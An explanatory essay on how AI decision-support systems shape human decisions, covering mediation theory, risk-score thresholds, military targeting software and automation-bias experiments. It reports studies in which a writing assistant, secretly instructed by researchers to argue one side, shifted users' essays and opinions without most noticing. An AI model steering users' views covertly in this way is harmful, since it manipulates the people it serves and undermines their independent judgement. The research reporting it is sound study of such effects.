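# How AI decision-support systems shape human decisions, and what that means for overseeing them

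## Decision support, control and mediation

A decision-support system is software that gives information, rankings, scores or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Doctors, recruiters and military staffs use such systems, as does anyone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job. Before the person decides, the software has often determined which facts they see, in what order and in what words. This raises two connected problems: how to tell what a system has contributed to a decision, and how people can oversee a system that affects the judgement they use to oversee it.

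Some definitions are wider. Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, counts the data sources, the analytical models and the human judgement around them as one "socio-technical arrangement". The narrower sense, in which the system is the software and the person stands outside it, makes it easier to ask what each of them contributes. Four plain cases show the range:

- A hospital's software reads patients' records and gives each patient a number from 0 to 100 for the danger of sudden deterioration. A doctor decides who goes to intensive care.
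- A recruiter opens 400 job applications that software has already sorted from best to worst, and picks ten people to interview.
- A tenant describes a quarrel with a landlord to a chatbot, gets three paragraphs of advice, and decides whether to pay or go to court.
- A programmer hands a task to an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself. Before it deletes a database table, the agent displays the command and waits for a click.

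The cases differ in how much work they leave to the person. The doctor with a risk score still has to think of the options, while the programmer only has to accept or reject a finished plan. Real systems often combine several of these functions. Slavina describes ANTICIPE, a prototype that NATO's research organisation tested in 2023, which searches many data streams for weak signals of a threat and attaches a recommended response to each alert, with yellow for preventive action, orange for mitigation and red for a major decision. The European Union's conflict early-warning system, in use since 2012, flags countries at risk of violence, and analysts add political judgement before diplomats act.

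### The neutral tool and the mediation view

A common view is that all this software is a tool. In a phrase from the political theorist Langdon Winner, quoted by Slavina, people see technologies as "neutral tools that can be used well or poorly". On this view, people direct the tool and using it doesn't change them. The hospital uses the score to pursue its aim, and if a patient dies, either the score was wrong or the doctor misused it. The view is useful because it makes clear whom to blame and gives inspectors two things to test, whether the output is accurate and whether the person can refuse it.

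Winner objected that a device can have consequences before anyone uses it for its stated purpose. His example was a set of low road bridges on Long Island, New York, which supposedly kept buses, and so poorer people, away from a public beach. Tromp, Hekkert and Verbeek (2011), in *Design for Socially Responsible Behavior*, retell the story as a thought experiment and add that, judging by the bus timetables, the bridges probably never stopped a bus. A stronger example, which Slavina takes from Lucas Introna, is the cash machine. Its design assumes a customer who can see the screen, read it and remember a PIN, so it excludes anyone who cannot, however well the bank uses the machine. Decision-support systems have similar assumptions built in, because somebody chose the training data and the tolerable rate of false alarms before the system was used for any patient.

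The mediation view goes further than Winner by holding that the user changes too. Mediation is the way a technology helps shape what its user perceives, considers and does, rather than just carrying out the user's intention. The idea comes from postphenomenology, a school that studies how people experience the world through particular devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* names the American philosopher Don Ihde as the school's main representative and credits Peter-Paul Verbeek, of the University of Twente, with refining the notion of mediation and adding a moral dimension.

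Mediation need not be intended, and it can shape behaviour without determining it. Verbeek's example, repeated by Tromp and colleagues, is the microwave oven, which made heating a single portion so easy that families came to eat together less often. Nobody designed it to do that, and a family that owns one can still eat together.

### What the ultrasound scan does

In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) developed this view in detail through a study of pregnancy scans as Dutch clinics then offered them. Clinicians used the first routine scan, between weeks 10 and 12, to date the pregnancy and to calculate the risk of Down's syndrome. They based the risk on the thickness of a fold at the neck of the fetus, usually together with a blood test. At 20 weeks, they used a second scan to check the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under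 conditions, until week 24, so the parents could still act on what the second scan revealed.

Verbeek points out that the scanner does more than make visible what was already there, which is all it does on the tool view. The screen enlarges a fetus a few centimetres long to about the size of a newborn and shows it floating free, without the mother's body around it. The parents can learn its sex and start to use a name. The fetus therefore appears as a separate person. It also appears as a patient, because the software measures its body and doctors use the measurements to estimate its risk of disease.

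The scan also turns the parents into people with a decision to make. Once it exists, declining it is a choice too, which they may have to defend to others who think it irresponsible. Verbeek remarks that even a couple who want only the due date will find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for a reaction to the neck fold.

Verbeek argues that the scan can influence parents in either direction. Finding a defect may lead them to end the pregnancy, while seeing something that looks like a baby may make them more attached to it. His evidence is interpretive and comes largely from earlier studies of pregnancy and imaging. He makes one claim about numbers, that the 20-week scan appears to increase abortions for milder defects such as a harelip, and cites a Dutch newspaper for it. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that the scan changes what parents have to decide than it is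 for any estimate of how often they decide differently.

The example is useful for thinking about decision support because the parents hold full formal authority throughout. The picture may also be perfectly accurate. An inspector who applied the tool view's two tests would therefore pass the scanner on both, but would miss that the scan had created the decision.

### Four ways of relating to a device

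Ihde divided mediation into four relations, according to the place the device takes between a person and the world. Verbeek (2015), in *Designing the Public Sphere*, gives a schema for each. The brackets group whatever the user deals with as one thing, and the arrow marks where the user's attention goes.

| Relation | Schema | Everyday example | Decision-support example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Glasses | An analyst studies a border through software that sharpens satellite images |
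| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | A thermometer | A doctor reads a patient's risk score |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | A cash machine | A tenant argues with a chatbot about a lease |
| Background | human (technology / world) | Air conditioning | A filter removes incomplete applications before the recruiter opens the list |

In an embodiment relation, the user looks through the device and soon stops noticing it. In a background relation, the user does not attend to the device at all, even though it shapes the conditions for everything else. For example, the recruiter may never learn that there was a filter.

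A risk score, like a thermometer, is "hermeneutic", meaning that its user has to interpret it. A thermometer shows a number instead of producing a sensation on the skin, so it is useful only to someone who knows the scale. Verbeek notes that an ultrasound scanner already contains one interpretation, because its makers had to decide how reflected sound becomes a picture. The viewer then interprets the picture. Similarly, the designers of a risk score decided how blood pressure, age and laboratory results become a 70, and the doctor must then work out whether 70 means a 70 per cent chance, a place in the top third of patients or only "worse than 60".

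A probability from a decision-support system differs from a thermometer reading because the user cannot perceive what it measures. A person who doubts a thermometer can put a hand in the water, but a doctor who looks at the patient still cannot see the probability. Verbeek's example of the radio telescope is a closer comparison. The telescope detects radiation that no eye can see, so the astronomer has no original view to compare with the image.

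Leaders may judge the risk of nuclear war by such a number. Slavina recounts a case from the international-relations scholar Kiggins about VRYAN, a Soviet intelligence network whose computer reduced thousands of military and economic figures to a single value for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. At 60 or 70, the leadership felt confident that nuclear war was avoidable. When the computer produced 45, they became alarmed. They could not observe this strength independently, so they relied on the number and a shared belief about what it meant.

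A chatbot fits the hermeneutic relation too, since the user has to interpret its text about leases or symptoms. But the user also deals with the chatbot itself as if with another party, which Ihde calls "alterity" (otherness). There is some evidence of how readily this happens. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) had people chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot they had built, and then interviewed them. Of 22 participants, 11 described Day as having its own agenda. The researchers then showed participants how Day worked, including the conversational goals they had programmed. All the participants revised their picture of Day but kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth".

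The group was small, and Day was a companion rather than an adviser. Those 11 people were not simply confused, because Day did have goals in the limited sense that its programmers had written some in. The finding still matters for decision support because knowing how a chatbot works did not stop people from treating it as somebody. In another part of the same research, software engineers related to coding agents as collaborators that appear to reason and decide. The programmer with the approval button may therefore be reading a command, which is a hermeneutic relation, while also responding to the agent as a colleague.

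Slavina warns that the four relations are simplifications and that complex systems mix them. Verbeek adds two more for newer devices. In immersion, a smart environment responds to the person inside it. In augmentation, the user sees the world through a device and reads a representation of it at the same time, as a doctor would if their glasses displayed the risk score beside the patient's face.

### Delegating work to things

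The French sociologist Bruno Latour came to a similar view. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) asks the reader to compare the work people would have to do without a device with the work they do with it. A hinged door lets visitors enter with a push, when otherwise each of them would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. Latour calls this transfer "delegation", since the carpenter has delegated the work to the hinge. The same comparison shows how much work a risk score replaces, because without it somebody would have to read every chart on the ward several times a day.

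People who delegate a task to a device have to adapt their own behaviour to it. A powerful spring closes a door reliably but also slams it, so visitors have to go through quickly and not follow one another too closely. Latour, following Madeleine Akrich, calls the behaviour that a device imposes on people "prescription". A risk score also prescribes behaviour, since nurses have to enter measurements in fixed fields at fixed hours or the score will be out of date.

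Delegation also shifts work in time. A human porter needs supervision every day, whereas a hinge needs almost no further work once the carpenter has fitted it. In a hospital, whoever set the alarm threshold two years ago still affects tonight's ward round without being there. Delegation can also change people's goals. In its summary of Latour's ideas, the online course platform FutureLearn gives the example of a speed bump, which changes the driver's goal from not endangering people to protecting the car's suspension. On a ward, "notice who is getting worse" may similarly turn into "clear the red numbers". Latour likes to write of hinges and door-closers as characters with morals, but his account of delegation does not depend on that, or on whether artefacts can have aims.

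### Where influence acts, and how

Latour opens his essay with a car that flashes a light and then sounds an alarm to get him to fasten his seat belt. He goes on to imagine a car that won't start until the belt is fastened, and then a belt that fastens automatically when the door closes. Each step applies the same rule with more force. *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) offers designers a scheme for classifying such differences.

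One part of the scheme, which Verbeek adapts from Steven Dorrestijn, classifies a technology's influence by where it acts on a person. Physical influence acts on the body, as a turnstile does. Cognitive influence works through information, such as the display of a smart energy meter. Contextual influence works through the surroundings. For example, a good rail service affects who drives to work without being directed at anyone in particular.

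The other part concerns the form of the influence and comes from the article by Tromp and colleagues, who sorted influences by how strong and how visible to the user they are.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a building of several storeys without a lift |
| Weak | Persuasive: a beep for an unfastened seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in the hall that gets colleagues talking |

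Any point of application can be combined with any form. Verbeek also asks designers to consider whether the effect falls on one user or on a whole practice, and whether it changes what people do or how they understand things.

Four hospitals could buy the same deterioration-score software and use it to influence staff in different ways. The first shows the score in red beside the patient's name. This influence is cognitive and persuasive, because the doctor sees the score and can ignore it. The second sorts the ward list by score without telling doctors, so that they are still fresh when they reach the high-scoring patients. This is also cognitive, but seductive. The third locks the discharge button for any patient above 80 until a senior colleague countersigns, which is coercive and about as physical as on-screen software can be. The fourth leaves patients below 20 off the night doctor's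 list. This influence is contextual and decisive, because those patients never come up and the doctor makes no decision about them. In any of the four hospitals, staff may after some months begin to speak of "a seventy" at handover, which is a change in the shared way of seeing patients.

A study of the score's accuracy could give the same result for all four hospitals, but the scheme distinguishes them. It also suggests an easy remedy for hidden influence. Visibility here means visibility to the user, so once a night doctor learns about the cut-off at 20, its influence is no longer hidden, even though the software hasn't changed. However, the scheme has no unit of force. Verbeek presents it as a heuristic for making an educated guess at the design stage, and it cannot predict how many doctors will follow the red number, which takes experiments to find out.

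### Two kinds of oversight

Oversight means that someone, the overseer, is assigned to check a system's output or actions and can intervene. The overseer may be the doctor who uses the score, a manager or an outside auditor. Control-based oversight gives people the power to approve, override, correct or stop what a system does. In the hospital, it would let the doctor overrule a score and let the management switch the software off. Mediation-based oversight examines and designs the system's influence on the people who use and check it. The hospital might investigate why low scorers vanish from the night list, or have doctors write down their own estimate before they see the score. Neither label is standard, and each covers work published under other names. Research on control uses terms such as "human in the loop", "human oversight" and "corrigibility" (building systems that accept correction),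 while research on influence uses "persuasive technology", "choice architecture" or, in Verbeek's phrase, the "accompaniment" of technology. Verbeek sees the two approaches as opposed, and wants people to give up the idea that they can control technology and instead govern their relations with it. A hospital can do both, and has reason to, because a doctor deciding whether to overrule a score has usually already seen it and may have been influenced by it.

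## What a system shows, leaves out and puts into words

Before a doctor sees a risk score, developers and managers have chosen what to predict, which data to use, when to sound an alarm, which options to list, how to rank them and how to word them.

### From the quantity to the ranked list

Developers first choose what to predict. Medical records don't directly record "sudden deterioration", so developers use a recorded event as a stand-in, such as a cardiac arrest, a death within 24 hours or a transfer to intensive care. Transfers are easy to count, but they depend partly on whether a bed was free and whether a doctor thought the patient would benefit. Software that predicts transfers therefore partly predicts the habits of past doctors. It may predict transfers very accurately and still give a low score to a frail patient in great danger, because doctors rarely transferred patients like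 that.

In a 2019 paper in Science, a team led by Ziad Obermeyer examined a commercial program that American health systems were using to pick patients for extra care. The program ranked people by how much their treatment was likely to cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. The program's designers had chosen the wrong quantity to predict. Testing how accurately it predicted cost would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted cost well.

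A system's suggestions also depend on the data chosen to train it. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (de Boer and Kudina, 2022) discusses Watson for Oncology, which IBM built to suggest cancer treatments and trained on data from a single New York hospital with generally affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that it favoured American prescribing practices, while they often give their patients lower doses to limit side effects. They had to check its suggestions against their own practice, and the system did not save the time and money expected.

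Then somebody sets the threshold for an alert. Suppose the score is a well-calibrated probability *p*, so that among patients with *p* = 0.1 about one in ten really does deteriorate. Let *M* be the harm of missing such a patient and *F* the cost of a needless visit to the bedside. If an alarm always prevents the harm, staying silent has an expected cost of *pM* and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The alarm is worthwhile when the first is larger than the second, which gives:

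*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed patient is 19 times as bad as a wasted visit, the alarm should sound when the predicted risk of deterioration is above 5 per cent, but if a missed patient is only four times as bad, the threshold should be 20 per cent. Managers who set it at 20 per cent are therefore treating a missed patient as four times as bad as a wasted visit, even if they were only thinking about nurses' complaints about the noise. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, is the same wherever the alarm is set, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't.

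The list of options can leave things out in a similar way. A screen that offers only "transfer" and "continue monitoring" doesn't prompt the doctor to ask what the patient wants, though a good doctor might still ask.

Ranking keeps every option available but affects which ones people examine. The recruiter with 400 sorted applications can open number 312 but probably won't. Some of the experimental evidence on ranking comes from politics. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, cite a 2015 report that biased search results could shift voting preferences without people's knowledge, by up to 80 per cent in some demographic groups. That figure is the maximum for particular groups, so we can infer little from it about the average voter. Epstein, Newland and Tang, in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,488 undecided American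 voters on simulated versions of Google, X and Alexa, and concluded that repeated exposure to content with the same slant can produce increasingly large shifts. These figures cannot be applied to hospitals, because a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than an undecided voter reading about candidates.

### What becomes a symptom

Machine learning can also change which signs a doctor looks for. *Co-designing diagnosis* (Kudina and de Boer, 2021) describes research by Tschandl and colleagues on software that classifies skin lesions. Doctors looking for pigmented actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage, tended to examine only the blemish. The researchers found that the software also used the surrounding skin, where long-term ultraviolet damage shows. After they taught trainee doctors to look there too, the trainees' accuracy in detecting the condition rose from 32.5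 to 47.3 per cent. The trainees still missed many cases, but they could now look for this sign without the software.

The same research showed how a ranked list can change a diagnosis. The software displayed possible diagnoses in order of probability, sometimes with colours. Less experienced doctors tended to switch to its suggestion when their own first diagnosis was not near the top of the list, and their accuracy improved by 26 per cent. More experienced specialists checked the alternatives and kept their original answer, which was correct. The benefit depended on the software being right, and Tschandl and colleagues warned that a faulty version could mislead doctors who had come to trust it.

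Doctors' attention is selective even without software. Kudina and de Boer describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, and 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it, although eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Results like this encourage the hope that software will make diagnosis objective, provided developers can remove its bias.

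Kudina and de Boer think this hope misunderstands diagnosis. They draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who argued that nobody can begin to interpret anything without prior expectations. A doctor with no expectations would have no reason to examine the lungs before the elbows. Drew Leder applied the idea to medicine and described the doctor as reading several "texts" against each other, including the patient's bodily experience, the patient's story, the physical examination and the output of instruments. On this account, a machine-learning system adds further expectations from its designers and data. Even if it worked equally well for every group of patients, it would still draw attention to some kinds of evidence and away from others.

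But the argument uses "bias" in two senses. In Gadamer's sense, it means the expectations that make interpretation possible, which no one can get rid of. In the usual sense, it means systematic error, which developers can measure and reduce. Kudina and de Boer themselves mention an example of this second kind, in which a system trained mostly on white men performs poorly when doctors use it for younger Black women. So the argument shows that removing bias is not enough, but it gives no reason to stop reducing systematic error.

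De Boer and Kudina fear that the patient's own account will be lost. These systems work with quantifiable data, so they present the patient as a set of values, and what the patient would have said about work, family or the history of the pain may get less attention. Patients then have to speak up to have their circumstances considered, and not everyone can. De Boer and Kudina ask whether this added responsibility should be called "empowerment", as developers like to call it. They class such changes as "soft impacts", meaning effects on roles, relationships and standards, which are harder to count than "hard impacts" such as the rate of misdiagnosis. Soft impacts also include changes in what people regard as normal or healthy, which can come to mean whatever the available technology can measure and treat.

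Supporters of medical AI predict the opposite, arguing that doctors will have more time to talk to patients if software does the routine work. De Boer and Kudina reply that new technology often brings new duties along with the time it saves, and they point to electronic health records as a warning. Both of their papers are philosophical analyses that rely on other people's findings. They did not measure whether patients say less or doctors listen less once a hospital adopts such a system, so the loss of the patient's account is a plausible but untested risk.

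### Selecting targets

Military decision-support systems involve the same choices, with much worse consequences for the people in the data. Some combine drone video, intercepted calls, satellite images and other sources into one picture. Others propose people or places to attack. A third type estimates how many civilians a strike is likely to kill, given the weapon, the building and the time of day.

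Armed forces have publicly confirmed some of this. In November 2023, Israel's military described on its website a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to analysts. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She also said people checked the software's output at every step.

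The value of such checks is harder to establish. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He wrote that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another said the number of targets kept changing with the army's threshold for counting someone as an operative, and that a broader definition had brought in police and civil-defence workers.

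The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. People without access to the system cannot determine which description is right. If the officers' account is accurate, the most important decisions were how to define an operative and where to set the threshold, and an analyst with 20 seconds could not reconsider either.

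A number can also change how people reason about the law. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Commanders must therefore compare two things that have no common unit. Software may estimate the harm, say at four civilian deaths, while the military advantage remains a matter of judgement. Instead of asking whether the harm is excessive, staff may then ask whether the estimate is below a limit fixed in advance, which is an easier but different question. Abraham's sources described such a limit, of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. The military replied that it assesses each target individually.

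The figure also looks more certain than it is, since "four" may be the middle of a range from zero to fifteen. It may affect how others later judge the commander, too. An officer who attacked after seeing a low estimate can cite it as a reason, while one who refused to attack may have to explain why. The estimate can still help, because a commander without one has to guess and may guess badly.

Supporters argue on that basis that these systems could spare civilians. Software could warn that a target is beside a hospital or show that a strike at night would kill fewer people than one at noon. It could also compare weapons faster than a tired staff officer can. Critics answer that the estimates depend on information about who is in a targeted building, which is often poor in war. They also object that speed makes more attacks possible. If a system halved the expected civilian deaths per strike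 but allowed an army to carry out three times as many strikes, expected civilian deaths would rise by half. Whether these systems protect civilians therefore depends on both the accuracy of the estimates and how armies use the time saved.

### An assistant that argues one side

Wording is the last of the choices, and researchers have tested its influence in experiments with large samples. In the earliest of these, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

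Judges who did not know the writers then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. The average opinion in the posts moved by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is half the standard deviation of 0.58 (an effect size, *d*, of 0.5).

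Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about their own views. In the unaided group, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers in the opposite direction (*d* = 0.19). The effect on what people said they believed was less than half as large as the effect on what they wrote, but it appeared after a single writing task of a few minutes.

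Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. What participants wrote still shifted when they spent four to six minutes on the post (*d* = 0.34). Most did not notice the assistant's slant, and even among those whose view it contradicted, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

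The experiment has limits. The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and gave the assistant a much stronger slant than a commercial product would normally have. They measured beliefs shortly after the task, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. They also did not ask for opinions beforehand, in case people felt bound by their answers, so the evidence for a change in belief comes from comparing groups, not from following individuals.

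In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how the influence works. They interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because most of the data comes from that experiment, the study explains the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

The interviews suggest that people began judging whether they agreed with the grey suggested text instead of working out what they thought themselves. They could agree with points they had not planned to make. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced the writing, because some people argued against them and so wrote about the assistant's topic anyway. Participants felt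 in control because they could refuse or edit anything, but, as Bhat and colleagues point out, they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

The logs are consistent with this account. Writers took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that reading its suggestions took up much of the time they would otherwise have saved. Their essays also covered a narrower range of topics than those of people who wrote alone, and the topics leaned towards those the assistant tended to suggest.

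An assistant can also change how an opinion comes across when nobody has told it to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited a version written by ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The writers seemed more politically extreme when they used AI, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. The experiment measured how readers saw the writers, so it does not show that the writers became more extreme.

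Most of these writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions look more extreme. The researchers therefore showed a new group of 669 writers a pop-up message before they edited and again before they chose a version. For some, the message warned about this effect. The warning made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect either.

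Such results matter wherever people sign text that software drafted. If a doctor signs an AI summary that changes "possibly an infection" to "infection", the next doctor reads a firmer opinion than the first one held.

### Having something to compare

In several of these cases, the people who corrected the system usually had their own knowledge or judgement to compare it with. The Taiwanese oncologists knew what doses they normally gave, and the experienced dermatologists had already examined the lesion and formed a view. In the 2023 writing experiment, 30 per cent of the people whose opinion the assistant's suggestions opposed noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those whose opinion they supported.

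Colleagues can provide a comparison too. Kudina and de Boer describe South Korean hospitals where at least five doctors, junior and senior, looked at the software's cancer-treatment options together and compared them with their own. This let junior doctors question both the software and their seniors. A colleague can also usually give reasons for a diagnosis, but many machine-learning systems cannot give reasons that a doctor can check.

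People may not use a comparison even when they have one. Every writer in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues had already written a paragraph without AI, and most still preferred the one produced with AI. But without any comparison, even a careful person has little chance of noticing what a system got wrong or left out. A commander who receives an estimate of four civilian deaths and has no other information about the building can only accept the figure or distrust it on general grounds. If the night doctor's list leaves out patients with low scores, the doctor has no figure to distrust and no recommendation to override for those patients, and a later review of the doctor's decisions will find none about them.

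## How a recommendation enters a person's judgement

A doctor examines a patient and puts the chance of sudden deterioration at 30 per cent. She then opens the software, which shows 70 per cent, and settles on 60. Psychologists measure such a move by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75

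A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the software, and a weight of 1 that she had adopted its figure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2006 review which found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's figure. At that rate, the doctor would have settled on about 43 per cent.

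### How much weight is right

The right weight depends on how accurate the doctor and the software are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. This is easiest to see with a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. Suppose neither the doctor nor the software is consistently too high or too low. Let *σ*₁ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the doctor's errors, *σ*₂ the typical size of the software's, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The weight of advice that makes the average squared error smallest is:

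*w* = (*σ*₁² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

If the doctor is typically wrong by four days and the software by two, and their errors are unrelated, *w* is 16/20, or 0.8. She should move most of the way to the software's figure but give her own estimate some weight, because her errors will sometimes cancel the software's. If the correlation is 0.5, *w* is 12/12, or 1, and she should adopt the software's figure, because her errors are too often in the same direction as the software's for her own estimate to help.

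The same overlap can also be a reason to ignore advice. If the doctor is typically wrong by two days and the software by four, the best weight for the software's estimate falls from 0.2 to 0 as the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.5. If the two are equally accurate, their estimates should get equal weight, though averaging them improves accuracy less the more their errors overlap.

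So a weight of 0.75 can be too high, too low or right. To find out which, the doctor would need a record of her own past errors as well as the software's, and few people keep one.

### When the adviser agrees

If the doctor and the software both start at 80 per cent, the weight of advice is undefined, because there is no gap between their estimates. Their agreement can still change what she believes. Suppose half of all patients who have a certain kind of fall have a fracture. The doctor and the software each put one such patient's chance of a fracture at 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. If they used entirely separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and she should now be 94 per cent sure. If they both relied on the same dark line in the X-ray, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 80 per cent.

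Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a model of this problem at MIT, described in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat evidence as separate cues and define the overlap, *λ*, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. When the person and the AI are equally capable, each opinion should get a weight of 1/(1 + *λ*). With no overlap, both opinions count in full, which gives the 94 per cent. With half the cues shared, the result is about 86 per cent. With complete overlap, each opinion counts half, which gives 80 per cent.

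A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice and ends at 94 per cent in every case. Economists call this correlation neglect. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, comparing this to an echo chamber, because an AI that repeats what a person already thinks makes them surer without adding evidence.

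In the model, double-counting can leave a person less accurate than they would be alone, but the loss is usually small. For example, by the paper's formula, someone who is right 76 per cent of the time drops to about 75 per cent if they give full weight to an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time and shares nine-tenths of its cues with them. Unjustified confidence is probably the greater danger, because a doctor who is 94 per cent sure may not order another test.

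Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI's answer, and answered again. Among the 315 people in the analysis, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. They would have gained more by trusting the AI further, since they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. (This weight applies to log-odds, so it is not equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.25.) GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AIs, scored 88.4 per cent alone, while people using it reached 85.1 per cent.

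Double-counting did little harm in this experiment. The researchers estimated the overlap at 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. In their model, when people trust an AI as little as these participants did, double-counting reduces accuracy only if the overlap is above about 86 per cent. The data also ruled out participants ignoring the overlap completely. Correlation neglect therefore remains a well-argued risk where a person and an AI share a lot of evidence, such as when a doctor and a program read the same scan, but ChatBench doesn't measure how large the risk is in those cases.

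Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule meant to choose better than people did between their own answers and the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the participants, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. The researchers suggest that people had an advantage over the rule because they could read each answer and judge its reasoning.

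### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss problems it does not flag, despite other available evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a doctor might send a stable patient to intensive care because a loose sensor has raised the patient's risk score to 85. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. The doctor might walk past a patient who is grey and sweating because the score is 12.

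In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students operated a simple flight simulator with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer aid, usually right, that announced events and recommended actions. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Many students with the aid also followed recommendations that the gauges contradicted.

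Medical researchers have mostly tested errors of commission, which are easier to study because an experimenter can plant wrong advice and see who follows it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

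A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

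Three doctors graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed set also lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent. Half the cases in the flawed set still came with correct advice, so the effect on the other half was probably about twice as large as these average differences.

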